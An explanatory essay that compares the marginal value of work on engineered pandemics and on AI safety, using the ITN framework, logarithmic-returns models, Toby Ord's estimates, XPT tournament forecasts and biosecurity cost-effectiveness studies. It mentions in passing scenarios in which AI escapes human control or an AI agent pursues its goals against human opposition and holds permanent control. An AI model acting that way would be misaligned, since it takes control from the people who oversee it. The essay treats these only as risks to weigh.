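# The opportunity-cost case for engineered pandemics and other existential risks over AI safety

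## What the argument claims and how the comparison works

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. People who work on these risks worry most about two technologies, advanced AI and biotechnology. Advanced AI might escape human control, and AI safety is the technical and policy work meant to prevent that and other AI catastrophes. Biotechnology might let someone alter or design a pathogen and release it, on purpose or by accident. Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and withstanding the engineered pandemic that could follow.

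AI safety and biosecurity compete for some of the same people and money. Many of these come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where time or money does the most good. Many members are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter most, or at least a great deal, in that choice. When a biologist retrains for AI policy, biosecurity loses a biologist. Economists call this kind of loss an opportunity cost, meaning the good that the best alternative use of the same resource would have done.

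1. Money and working time are limited, so what goes to one existential risk does not go to another.
2. AI may well be the largest of these risks.
3. Even so, the next worker or dollar would remove more existential risk in another field, most often the prevention of engineered pandemics.
4. The next worker or dollar should therefore go to that other field.

The claim is about where the next unit of effort should go, given everything others already do. AI safety could still deserve most of the total effort.

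Someone can also accept the argument and be very frightened of AI. A person who thinks advanced AI threatens nobody's survival would send the biologist back to the laboratory too, but that person rejects the argument's second premise. People who hold that AI's present harms (biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs) matter more than extinction are disputing which harms should count, and their position gives no reason to favour pandemic work. Ajeya Cotra gives a clear example of the opportunity-cost view in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025). She rates the existential risk from AI many times higher than the risk from biology and still advises some people to leave AI for biosecurity. Opponents mostly dispute the third premise. *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, an essay on the movement's online forum, maintains that AI work is a better choice than the next-best option even after diminishing returns,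 where each further unit of effort in a field achieves less than the one before.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

To test the third premise one needs a way to estimate what one more unit of effort does. The usual tool goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who devised it around 2013 at the project that became Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it exact definitions in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*:

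- Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra person or dollar.

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. One recruit to a field of 50 people is a 2% increase, while one recruit to a field of 1,000 is a 0.1% increase. If both problems respond equally well to a given percentage increase, the recruit to the small field solves twenty times as large a share of a problem. Whether joining the small field is the better use of a career depends on how much bigger the other problem is.

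The definitions matter because everyday usage blurs them. If "tractable" means that a dollar achieves a lot, then tractability already reflects how few people work on the problem, and a separate score for neglectedness counts this twice. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, avoids this by asking what fraction of the remaining problem would be solved by doubling direct effort. It also warns that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away, since a field may be empty because nobody can make progress there. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight altogether.

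Tractability differs less between fields than one might think, according to the 2022 essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times more tractable would be more or less solved after one doubling, and such easy opportunities are rarely left untaken. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources, for the same 10% chance. Most problems therefore fall within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a 100-fold range. Anyone who concedes that AI risk is 300 times larger than some rival, and hopes to make up the difference on tractability alone, is claiming a gap three times wider than that range.

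Some problems are exceptions because nobody knows how to approach them, and AI safety may be one. Teleportation is hopeless because physicists have no plan of attack. A commenter on the essay pointed to a remark by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, that its staff saw no promising angle on the core of the AI problem. A reader who believed that in 2022 had a reason to put the tractability of AI safety far below the usual range, and so to favour work on pandemics.

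### The logarithmic model and the break-even point

A simple formula puts the pieces together. Let p be the size of a risk, x the effort that has gone into reducing it, and k its tractability, and suppose that this effort removes a share k·ln(x) of the risk, where ln is the natural logarithm. The total reduction is then p·k·ln(x). The slope of ln(x) is 1/x, so the next unit of effort is worth

p·k/x

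which is importance times tractability times neglectedness. Every doubling of effort removes the same share of the risk, k·ln(2), or about 0.69k. A field where a doubling would solve 10% of the problem therefore has a k of about 0.14. In a comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a reader suggested treating AI safety in just this way, with a relative risk reduction of perhaps 5–10% for each doubling of cumulative effort. The reader's point was that dividing a field's whole achievement by its headcount flatters the newcomer, since the first 500 researchers surely do more than half of what 1,000 would do.

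Now write p₁, k₁ and x₁ for AI safety and p₂, k₂ and x₂ for biosecurity. The next unit of effort does equal good in both when p₁·k₁/x₁ = p₂·k₂/x₂, or, rearranged:

x₁/x₂ = (p₁/p₂) · (k₁/k₂)

The argument compares the ratios of AI safety to biosecurity in effort, risk and tractability. The next worker should go to biosecurity if the effort ratio is greater than the risk ratio times the tractability ratio, and to AI safety if it is smaller.

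Suppose, using invented figures, that AI carries a 10% existential risk and has 1,000 people working on it, engineered pandemics carry a 1% risk and have 50 people, and k is 0.14 for both. One more person in AI safety removes about 14 millionths of existential risk, while one more in biosecurity removes about 28 millionths. The extra person does twice as much in biosecurity because the risk is a tenth as large but the field has only a twentieth as many people. After about 45 people have moved from AI safety to biosecurity, leaving roughly 955 and 95, an extra person removes about the same amount of risk in either field. The argument then no longer supports moving anyone, so more than nine-tenths of the AI safety workforce should stay where it is.

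A factor of two is also well within the error of such estimates. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points equal a factor of ten. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of 100, and treats gaps of up to three points, about thirtyfold, as closer to a toss-up. Most of the dispute between AI safety and biosecurity is over smaller gaps than that.

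The formula does not account for how risks interact. Averting a pandemic is worth less if AI would have ended civilisation anyway, so strictly one should multiply the gain from averting a pandemic by the chance of surviving AI. A 10% risk from AI reduces the value of biosecurity by a tenth, and a 90% risk reduces it by nine-tenths. A comment on *People do not allocate enough resources to risks* makes the general point that one can add up risk reductions only when every risk is small.

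### What the logarithm assumes

Cotton-Barratt worked out a justification for using a logarithm while at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. It assumes that a field consists of separate problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many take ten days as take a hundred or a thousand. It also assumes that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Workers who start with the easiest problems will finish the ten-day ones, then spend ten times as long on the hundred-day ones for about the same total benefit, and so on. Multiplying total effort by a given factor therefore adds about the same amount of progress each time, which means that progress grows with the logarithm of effort.

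The result still holds roughly under some changes in how people choose their problems. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which workers tackle 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the last. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cut the value of the next unit by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems spread over a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

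The history of science provides some evidence for logarithmic returns. In a companion piece, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Approvals of new drugs in the United States follow the same pattern. But both are mature enterprises, and Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to break down at the very start and the very end of a field. He mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones, though it used the number of leading contributors as a rough measure of progress.

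The strength of the argument that biosecurity is less crowded than AI safety depends largely on how fast returns diminish. If AI risk is ten times larger and all else is equal, logarithmic returns favour biosecurity only once AI safety is more than ten times as crowded. On a square-root curve, where the value of the next unit falls with the square root of effort, that threshold rises to a hundred times. Gentler curves raise it further. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy in 2021 modelled the returns of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, with a curve on which marginal value falls as effort to the power 0.375. With that exponent, AI safety would have to be over 400 times as crowded. The same funder later described logarithmic returns as its default assumption for grantmaking, though AI safety and biosecurity against the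 worst pandemics are both young fields.

Returns can also rise as more people join a field. A small group may need to reach a certain size before it achieves anything, and *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, from the career guide 80,000 Hours, says this can happen while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. *Increasing returns to effort are common* gives the example of a winner-takes-all contest, where only the effort that puts a competitor ahead is rewarded. When returns rise, the next person achieves less in an empty field than in one where others already work.

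A commenter on the tractability essay called the logarithmic model an ignorance prior, a starting guess for someone who knows nothing about a problem's details. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a great deal. Anyone who knew what a vaccine campaign or a biosecurity project cost could discard the model. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, similarly favours comparing particular interventions across causes, because returns diminish project by project and a judgement about a whole cause becomes outdated as its best projects become fully funded.

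### Comparative advantage

So far the workers have been interchangeable. Suppose instead that two workers differ, and would remove the following units of risk in each field.

| | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 10 | 8 |
| Worker B | 6 | 1 |

If each field has one place, A should take biosecurity and B should take AI safety, for a total of 14 units rather than the 11 they would produce the other way round. A is better than B at AI safety and does more good there than in biosecurity, but A gives up only 2 units by moving to biosecurity, while B would give up 5. The person who gives up least by taking a task has the comparative advantage in it, even if someone else is better at it.

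If places are unlimited and returns are constant, the conclusion reverses, and both A and B should work on AI safety, for a total of 16. Comparative advantage matters only when places are limited or returns diminish enough. If A takes the first place in AI safety and B's work in the second is worth a fraction f of its full value, together they produce 10 + 6f, which is more than 14 as long as f is above two-thirds.

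80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* draws the same lesson from a similar pair, and says comparative advantage can also arise from complementarity, such as that between donors and the people whose salaries they pay. It also points out that the lesson holds only if the other people respond. If B insists on the only biosecurity post, A should go into AI safety and accept 11. It adds that in a large population, returns may diminish very little from one worker to the next. In a field of 1,000 on the logarithmic curve, the next recruit is worth only a tenth of a percent less than the last, so A can usually ignore B and compare 10 with 8, which already account for how crowded each field is. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* says that cases like the one with two friends and two jobs are pretty rare, and that the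 theory misleads people more often than it helps them.

### Worker, donor, community

In practice the reasoning comes in three forms, and what would refute one of them may leave the others standing.

A worker can cite their skills as a reason to choose another risk over AI safety. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* urges people to follow personal fit, meaning how productive they would be in a field compared with a typical entrant, even into a cause they do not rank first. 80,000 Hours describes Greg Lewis, a doctor who moved into research on biological risk partly because few of the movement's other researchers had medical training. In the formula, fit is one more multiplier. If AI risk is ten times larger, AI safety is five times more crowded and tractability is equal, a person's fit for biosecurity has to be more than twice their fit for AI safety to make biosecurity the better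 choice. A virologist could easily meet that threshold, but a generalist may find it hard.

The comparison also depends on whether the worker can find a job where they are needed. *Is biosecurity oversaturated?* repeats a rumour that each technical post attracts 50 or more qualified applicants. If that is right, whoever gets the job adds only the difference between their work and what the runner-up would have done. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* reports that leading people in the field have a plan and money but too few entrepreneurs who can run a large project unsupervised. Both accounts are second-hand, and both could be true, since the field could have many applicants for technical posts but too few people to found new organisations.

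Donors can do more good by funding what others will not. In *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*, Simnegar imagines ten managers who each invest $1 million of a shared fund. Alice wants 70% of the whole fund in stocks and 30% in bonds, but the other nine have announced that they will buy only stocks. She should therefore put her entire million into bonds, although she prefers stocks. By the same logic, a donor who thinks AI safety matters most may give every dollar to biosecurity if they think large funders have neglected it. This depends on whose money the donor counts. One commenter saw no reason to count only effective altruists' giving, since governments and other foundations spend too. The choice changes x, sometimes enormously. It also matters for displacement, where a gift replaces money that someone else, such as an AI company, would have supplied.

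The last form of the argument is about how a whole community divides its effort. 80,000 Hours calls this the portfolio approach, which means estimating the ideal split of people across problems and then asking which way the current split should move. Under the logarithmic model, the ideal split is proportional to p·k, so a community should nearly always have people in both fields. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* makes this form of the argument, expressing a suspicion that too many people have moved into AI alignment, partly because the work has higher status, and that too few work on biology.

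Advice to a community works less well when its members disagree or all act on it at once. A commenter on Simnegar's essay imagined 100 managers, half of whom want only stocks and half an even mix of stocks and bonds. If each invests according to their own view, the fund ends up with 25% in bonds. If the second group buys only bonds to offset the first, the whole fund ends up evenly mixed and the first group's view has no effect. When members all act at once, too many may move. In the invented example above, moving 45 people from AI safety to biosecurity was enough to make an extra person equally useful in either field. If 200 people read the same essay and move, biosecurity has 250 workers and AI safety has 800, and the next person does three times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity.

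## Toby Ord's risk estimates and the balance of people between the two fields

Applying the logarithmic model to real people requires an estimate of each risk. The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He gave nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics about 1 in 10,000.

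A biosecurity worker later compared Ord's risk estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with a count of where effective altruists worked, and argued that the movement had too few people in biosecurity. The arithmetic is short, but the answer can change depending on where the estimates come from.

### Where Ord's figures come from

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord called his figures best guesses that were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten. On AI, his book *The Precipice* concentrated on a scenario associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk, in which an AI agent pursues its goals against human opposition. One of his main worries about pandemics was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an existing pathogen deadlier or more transmissible, because pathogens escape from laboratories more often than people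 realise. He kept the figure for nuclear war low partly because nobody knew how an all-out war with existing arsenals could lead to extinction.

Ord also warned readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. The essay itself raises the concern that people will anchor on them too strongly.

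Rounding could greatly affect the ratio between Ord's two estimates. On a logarithmic scale, 1 in 30 is about halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. If Ord rounded to the nearest half-step, his "1 in 10" for AI could stand for anything from about 6% to 18%, and his "1 in 30" for engineered pandemics for anything from about 2% to 6%. The risk from AI could then be anywhere from about equal to the risk from engineered pandemics to about ten times as large.

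Ord gave no new numbers in the 2024 talk. He said that nuclear risk had gone up and climate risk down, but that he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. The good news on pandemics was that several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, when most experts had expected the first to take at least two. But gain-of-function research had continued much as before, and language models might help more people make dangerous pathogens. On AI, he thought it helped somewhat that the leading systems were now language models, which are not inherently agents and are trained on a vast amount of text about human values. Governments had also begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. The threefold ratio between the two risks is therefore still Ord's most recent estimate.

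### The argument from 18% and 4%

The staffing figures came from a presentation by Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours. Of engaged effective altruists, 4% worked on biosecurity and 18% worked on AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. AI alignment therefore had 4.5 times as many people as biosecurity, while Ord's estimate of the risk from AI was only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics. The biosecurity worker was moderately confident that more people should move into biosecurity, and admitted leaving out a lot of nuance.

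If tractability is equal, the logarithmic model values the next person at the risk divided by the effort so far. With effort measured as the percentage of the movement's people working in each field, this gives 10/18, or about 0.56, for AI alignment and 3.33/4, or about 0.83, for biosecurity. By this model, the next person does about 1.5 times as much good in biosecurity.

This argument supports only a fairly small shift. The two fields together had 22% of the people in the movement, and a three-to-one split would put 16.5% in AI alignment and 5.5% in biosecurity. Reaching that split would require one in twelve of the alignment people to move to biosecurity, and the model doesn't justify moving any more.

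The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. On a square-root curve, having 4.5 times as many people makes the next person's work only about 2.1 times less valuable, and the next person does 1.4 times as much good in AI alignment. Alignment loses this advantage if marginal value falls with effort to a power above about 0.73, as it does with logarithmic returns, where the power is 1. Nobody knows either field's curve well enough to say whether the power is above or below 0.73.

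### Counting one community

The 18% and the 4% cover only effective altruists, but the value of the next worker depends on everyone who already works on the problem. Vaccine developers and public health agencies outside the movement also reduce pandemic risk, and AI companies and universities employ safety researchers who have no connection with it.

A small amount of outside effort would cancel biosecurity's advantage. Suppose that people outside the movement do half as much to prevent existential pandemics as its own biosecurity workers do, and that nobody outside works on AI safety. Biosecurity then has the equivalent of 6% of the movement and AI alignment has 18%, a ratio of exactly three, which matches the ratio of Ord's risk estimates. Any further outside work on pandemics would favour AI. Outside work on AI safety would favour biosecurity, but it takes three units of it to offset one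 unit of outside work on pandemics.

It is hard to decide how much outside effort to count, because most public health work concerns ordinary disease, and a hospital infection team does very little to stop a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible. But governments employ so many people in public health that a small fraction of them could easily outnumber half of the movement's biosecurity staff. The ratio of 4.5 can stand if almost none of this work bears on the worst pandemics, but if even a little of it does, the ratio should be lower, unless outside work on AI safety makes up the difference.

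### Whether the two problems are equally tractable

The biosecurity worker thought pandemic preparedness was unusually tractable at the time, which would make biosecurity's advantage greater than 1.5. But the advantage would disappear if AI safety were instead 1.5 times as tractable as biosecurity, a small difference for such comparisons.

Ord's 2024 talk has evidence on both sides. He was excited about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal an unknown pathogen before anyone falls ill. He was also hopeful about cleaning indoor air with better filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light. These technologies work against both natural and engineered pathogens, require little of the public and are hard to misuse. Projects like these mean that another engineer would have useful work to do in the field.

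The politics disappointed him. People in biosecurity had expected governments to panic after COVID-19, overspend for a while and then lose interest, and had planned to save some of the money for later. But spending on defences against future pandemics was weak in Britain and weaker in the United States, so there was little to save. He also noted that the early unity against the disease gave way to political polarisation within months. The case for high tractability is therefore better for engineering than for policy, and anyone hoping to persuade governments had less reason to expect quick progress than the comment suggested.

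### A forecasting tournament on both risks

The argument also needs risk estimates from people other than Ord. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast both risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 80 were experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and 89 were "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions that would be settled within two years.

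Participants answered 59 questions in four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that they first forecast alone, then superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers next merged superforecaster groups with expert groups, and the two sides tried to persuade each other.

The institute could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for the long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. It also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

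The median expert put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, and that the experts were especially pessimistic about AI.

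Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute took the questions about extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders feared an information hazard. Participants trying to win an argument about engineered plagues might write down true information that could help someone do harm. The institute instead asked these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament, with no discussion and no written reasons. Only 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts answered the closing survey.

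In both sets of questions, a catastrophe was an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians for AI, and Williams gives those for engineered pathogens. The table adds Ord's figures and keeps the staffing ratio at 4.5, so that only the risk estimates vary. All the tournament figures are for 2100.

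| Who and what | AI | Engineered pathogens | Risk ratio | Where the next person does more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% | 3 | Biosecurity, by 1.5 times |
| Experts, extinction | 3% | 1% | 3 | Biosecurity, by 1.5 times |
| Experts, catastrophe | 12% | 3% | 4 | Biosecurity, by 1.1 times |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 | AI safety, by 8.4 times |
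| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 | Biosecurity, by 1.7 times |

The experts put the chance of extinction from AI at less than a third of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from AI, but their ratio of AI risk to engineered pandemic risk is the same as his. Only the superforecasters' extinction figures favour AI safety, and by a wide margin.

### Why the superforecasters' extinction figures stand apart

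The difference lies in how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figure by their catastrophe figure gives roughly a 1 in 6 chance for an AI catastrophe, but only 1 in 80 for an engineered pandemic. The same division gives 1 in 4 for AI experts on AI and 1 in 3 for biorisk experts on engineered pandemics. These figures are rough, because a ratio of medians need not match what any one person believed. Superforecasters and biorisk experts were within a factor of four on whether an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity, but a factor of 100 apart on whether one would kill nearly everybody. The 2022 debate over longtermist careers also depended on that second question.

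The choice between the two fields therefore depends as much on which harm readers want to prevent as on which group they trust. Someone who mainly wants to prevent mass death can use the superforecasters' catastrophe figures and still send the next person to biosecurity, while a longtermist who accepts the same forecasters' views on extinction should send that person to AI safety.

Existential risk is also a wider category than extinction. Ord's 10% estimate for AI includes outcomes in which humans survive but AI systems hold permanent control, which the tournament's extinction question excluded. A pandemic that left millions alive would count as an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed civilisation beyond recovery. If AI is more likely to cause permanent loss of control than a pandemic is to cause permanent collapse, the ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk is higher for existential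 risk than for extinction, which strengthens the case for AI safety.

### Doubt about AI usually extends to pandemics

Scepticism about AI strengthens the case for biosecurity only if the sceptic's estimate for pandemics falls by a smaller factor. The superforecasters' extinction estimate is about eight times lower than the experts' for AI and a hundred times lower for engineered pathogens. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants who gave higher figures for AI also gave higher figures on average for biological and nuclear risks, so many of those who doubted one disaster probably doubted the others.

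This makes it a mistake to take each figure from whichever source suits the argument. Someone could pair the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI with Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics and conclude that the next person does about 40 times as much good in biosecurity as in AI safety. Neither Ord nor the typical superforecaster believed anything close to this. Someone who does hold both views has a very strong reason to work on pandemics, but they already think pandemics are the larger risk and don't need an argument about crowding.

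### How far to trust the pathogen figures

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as "the gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, though it accepts that they may be wrong. That description is generous when the forecasts are used to compare pathogens with AI, because the AI medians come from people who argued for months, while the pathogen medians come from people who filled in a survey.

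The superforecasters' 0.01% was also unstable. Williams reports that their estimated risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by about a factor of ten between the opening and closing surveys, so the earlier figure was near 0.1%. Their final estimate for AI, 0.38%, is about four times that, and at that ratio the next person does slightly more good in biosecurity. Almost all of AI safety's advantage in the superforecasters' row therefore comes from a revision they were not asked to explain. The experts' estimate rose slightly over the same period.

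The AI and pathogen medians in the table also come from different groups of respondents. The AI medians cover everyone who forecast AI extinction in the main tournament, while the pathogen medians cover only those who stayed for the closing survey. Hadshar gives lower AI medians for people who answered that survey, 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. With these medians, the ratios become about 22 and 2. AI safety is then ahead by a factor of five on the superforecasters' figures, and biosecurity is ahead by a factor of a little over two on the experts' figures.

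Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. In a related survey, members of the public put the risk of extinction at 5% when asked for a percentage and at 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. An employee of the institute expected the wording to affect tournament participants less, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. Still, an error of even a factor of ten in the 0.01% estimate would overturn the result.

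The problem with the expert figures is who took part. The ratio of three compares 29 AI experts' opinion of the risk from AI with seven biorisk experts' opinion of the risk from pathogens, so it doesn't describe any single group's view of both. The institute had recruited partly through organisations that study existential risk. In a reply to a reader, it said that its biorisk experts were probably more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference, and Williams's article now makes this clear. About 42% of all the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

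One participant also suspected that many people had anchored on Ord's 10%, which appeared in the background material for the AI questions. If so, the close match between the experts' ratio and Ord's is poor evidence that either is right. The ranking of the two risks is better supported, because every group in the tournament, including experts in unrelated fields, rated AI as more likely than biology to cause extinction.

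### Which forecasters did better

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the shorter-range questions that now have answers. AI progress surprised both superforecasters and experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. Across that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

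One might raise the superforecasters' AI figure for that reason, which would increase a ratio that already favours AI safety. But preferring the experts on everything would be a mistake. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and accuracy had no clear relation to how worried a participant was about the long run. A participant who forecast benchmark scores badly could still be right that killing nearly everyone is very hard.

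### What the forecasters would do with more money and people

The tournament also included direct questions about where additional resources should go, which is rare. In surveys at the start and end, participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, and how they would assign 100 new researchers who could work in any field. According to Hadshar, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of both in both surveys. Participants also said how they would split $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. AI again came first, except in the superforecasters' closing survey, where it came second to nuclear weapons.

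These answers count against the claim that the next worker or dollar should go to biosecurity, because the people giving them could allow for crowding and tractability as well as risk. Hadshar suggests that the forecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, but they may have known little about how many people worked in each field. They were also willing to divide the money, which suggests they were not reasoning strictly about the margin. A sum of $10,000 is too small to change the returns in any of these fields, so all of it should go wherever the first dollar does the most good.

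### Other estimates

Older estimates differ on which field they favour. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave medians of 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI and about 2% for extinction from biology by 2100, a ratio of 2.4. With the 18% and 4% staffing split, that favours biosecurity by 1.8 times. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site, were 1.9% for extinction from AI and 0.17% for a biological disaster that killed more than 95% of people. That ratio of about 11 favours AI safety by 2.5 times, although the two questions describe different outcomes.

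After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study of AI risk alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. With 4.5 times as many people in AI alignment as in biosecurity, a concerned participant should send the next person to biosecurity only if engineered pandemics carry an existential risk above 4.4%, which is higher than Ord's estimate. For a sceptic the threshold is about 0.03%, nearly three times the typical superforecaster's estimate of the chance that engineered pathogens cause extinction.

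## Cost-effectiveness models that set biosecurity and emergency food against AI safety

Risk estimates and headcounts don't show how much risk a given amount of money would remove. Two people can agree that AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics but disagree about whether $100 million would remove a tenth of either risk or a millionth. Cost-effectiveness models estimate this by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the damage it would do and by the share of that damage a programme would prevent, then comparing the result with the programme's cost.

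### Three estimates of extinction from biological weapons

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) asked whether governments that already pay for ordinary biosecurity should also pay to prevent human extinction. Because there is no historical record of such an event, they estimated the risk in three ways.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey, an informal poll at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one.

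Another estimate started from the risk posed by laboratory research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Gryphon Scientific had estimated the yearly chance that an accident in an American laboratory starts a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research. That gave a yearly chance of a pandemic of 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in existential catastrophe, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting yearly risk of existential catastrophe was between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million.

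The last estimate was based on a power law in the death tolls of terrorist attacks and wars, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a roughly constant factor. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons the factor is about three, so attacks that kill 1,000 people are about 30 times rarer than attacks that kill one. If the pattern extends to five billion deaths, 14 in a million attacks would kill that many people. If there is one attack a year, and a one in ten chance that such a death toll leads to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. Similar reasoning about biological warfare gave 0.5 in a million.

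Over a century, the estimates range from 0.00016% to 2%, a more than 12,000-fold difference. The two lower estimates rely on past data, so they leave out people's biggest worry, that designing a pathogen may become cheap and easy. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged this and called these estimates conservative. The 2% estimate can reflect that worry, but it comes from people who chose to attend a conference on catastrophes and had no training in giving probabilities.

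### What $250 billion would buy

Millett and Snyder-Beattie based the programme on a World Bank estimate that it would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, and that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They put the cost over a century at about $250 billion. They assumed the programme would cut existential risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design a pathogen to defeat medical defences.

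Their formula for the cost per life-year saved is

C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost, N the expected number of catastrophes in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. For extinction they imagined 10 billion people living for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and rounded the product down to 10¹⁶ life-years. With the survey's 2%, the cost is $250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or 12.5 cents per life-year. The laboratory estimate gives $31 to $1,600, and the power law gives $18 to $50. Using the same programme to prevent attacks that kill tens of thousands of people costs at least $250,000 per life-year.

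These low prices depend on counting people who do not yet exist. With future benefits discounted at 5% a year, the survey's 2% estimate gives $1,300 per life-year, which is still a good price by the standards of rich countries' health services. The laboratory estimate gives at least $330,000 per life-year, which is too expensive by those standards.

### What AI safety would have to achieve for the same money

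Millett and Snyder-Beattie made comparisons only within biosecurity, so their paper has no figures for AI. But an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would eliminate as many future life-years as a pandemic that did. A $250 billion AI safety programme would therefore be as cost-effective as their biosecurity programme if it removed the same amount of existential risk. The table shows the calculation for an AI risk of 10%, which was Ord's estimate.

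| Estimate of biological risk | Risk over a century | Risk removed by a 1% cut | Matching cut in a 10% AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemics | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 part in 500 |
| Power law | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 710,000 | 1 part in 200,000 to 1 in 71,000 |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 1 part in 6 million to 1 in 125,000 |

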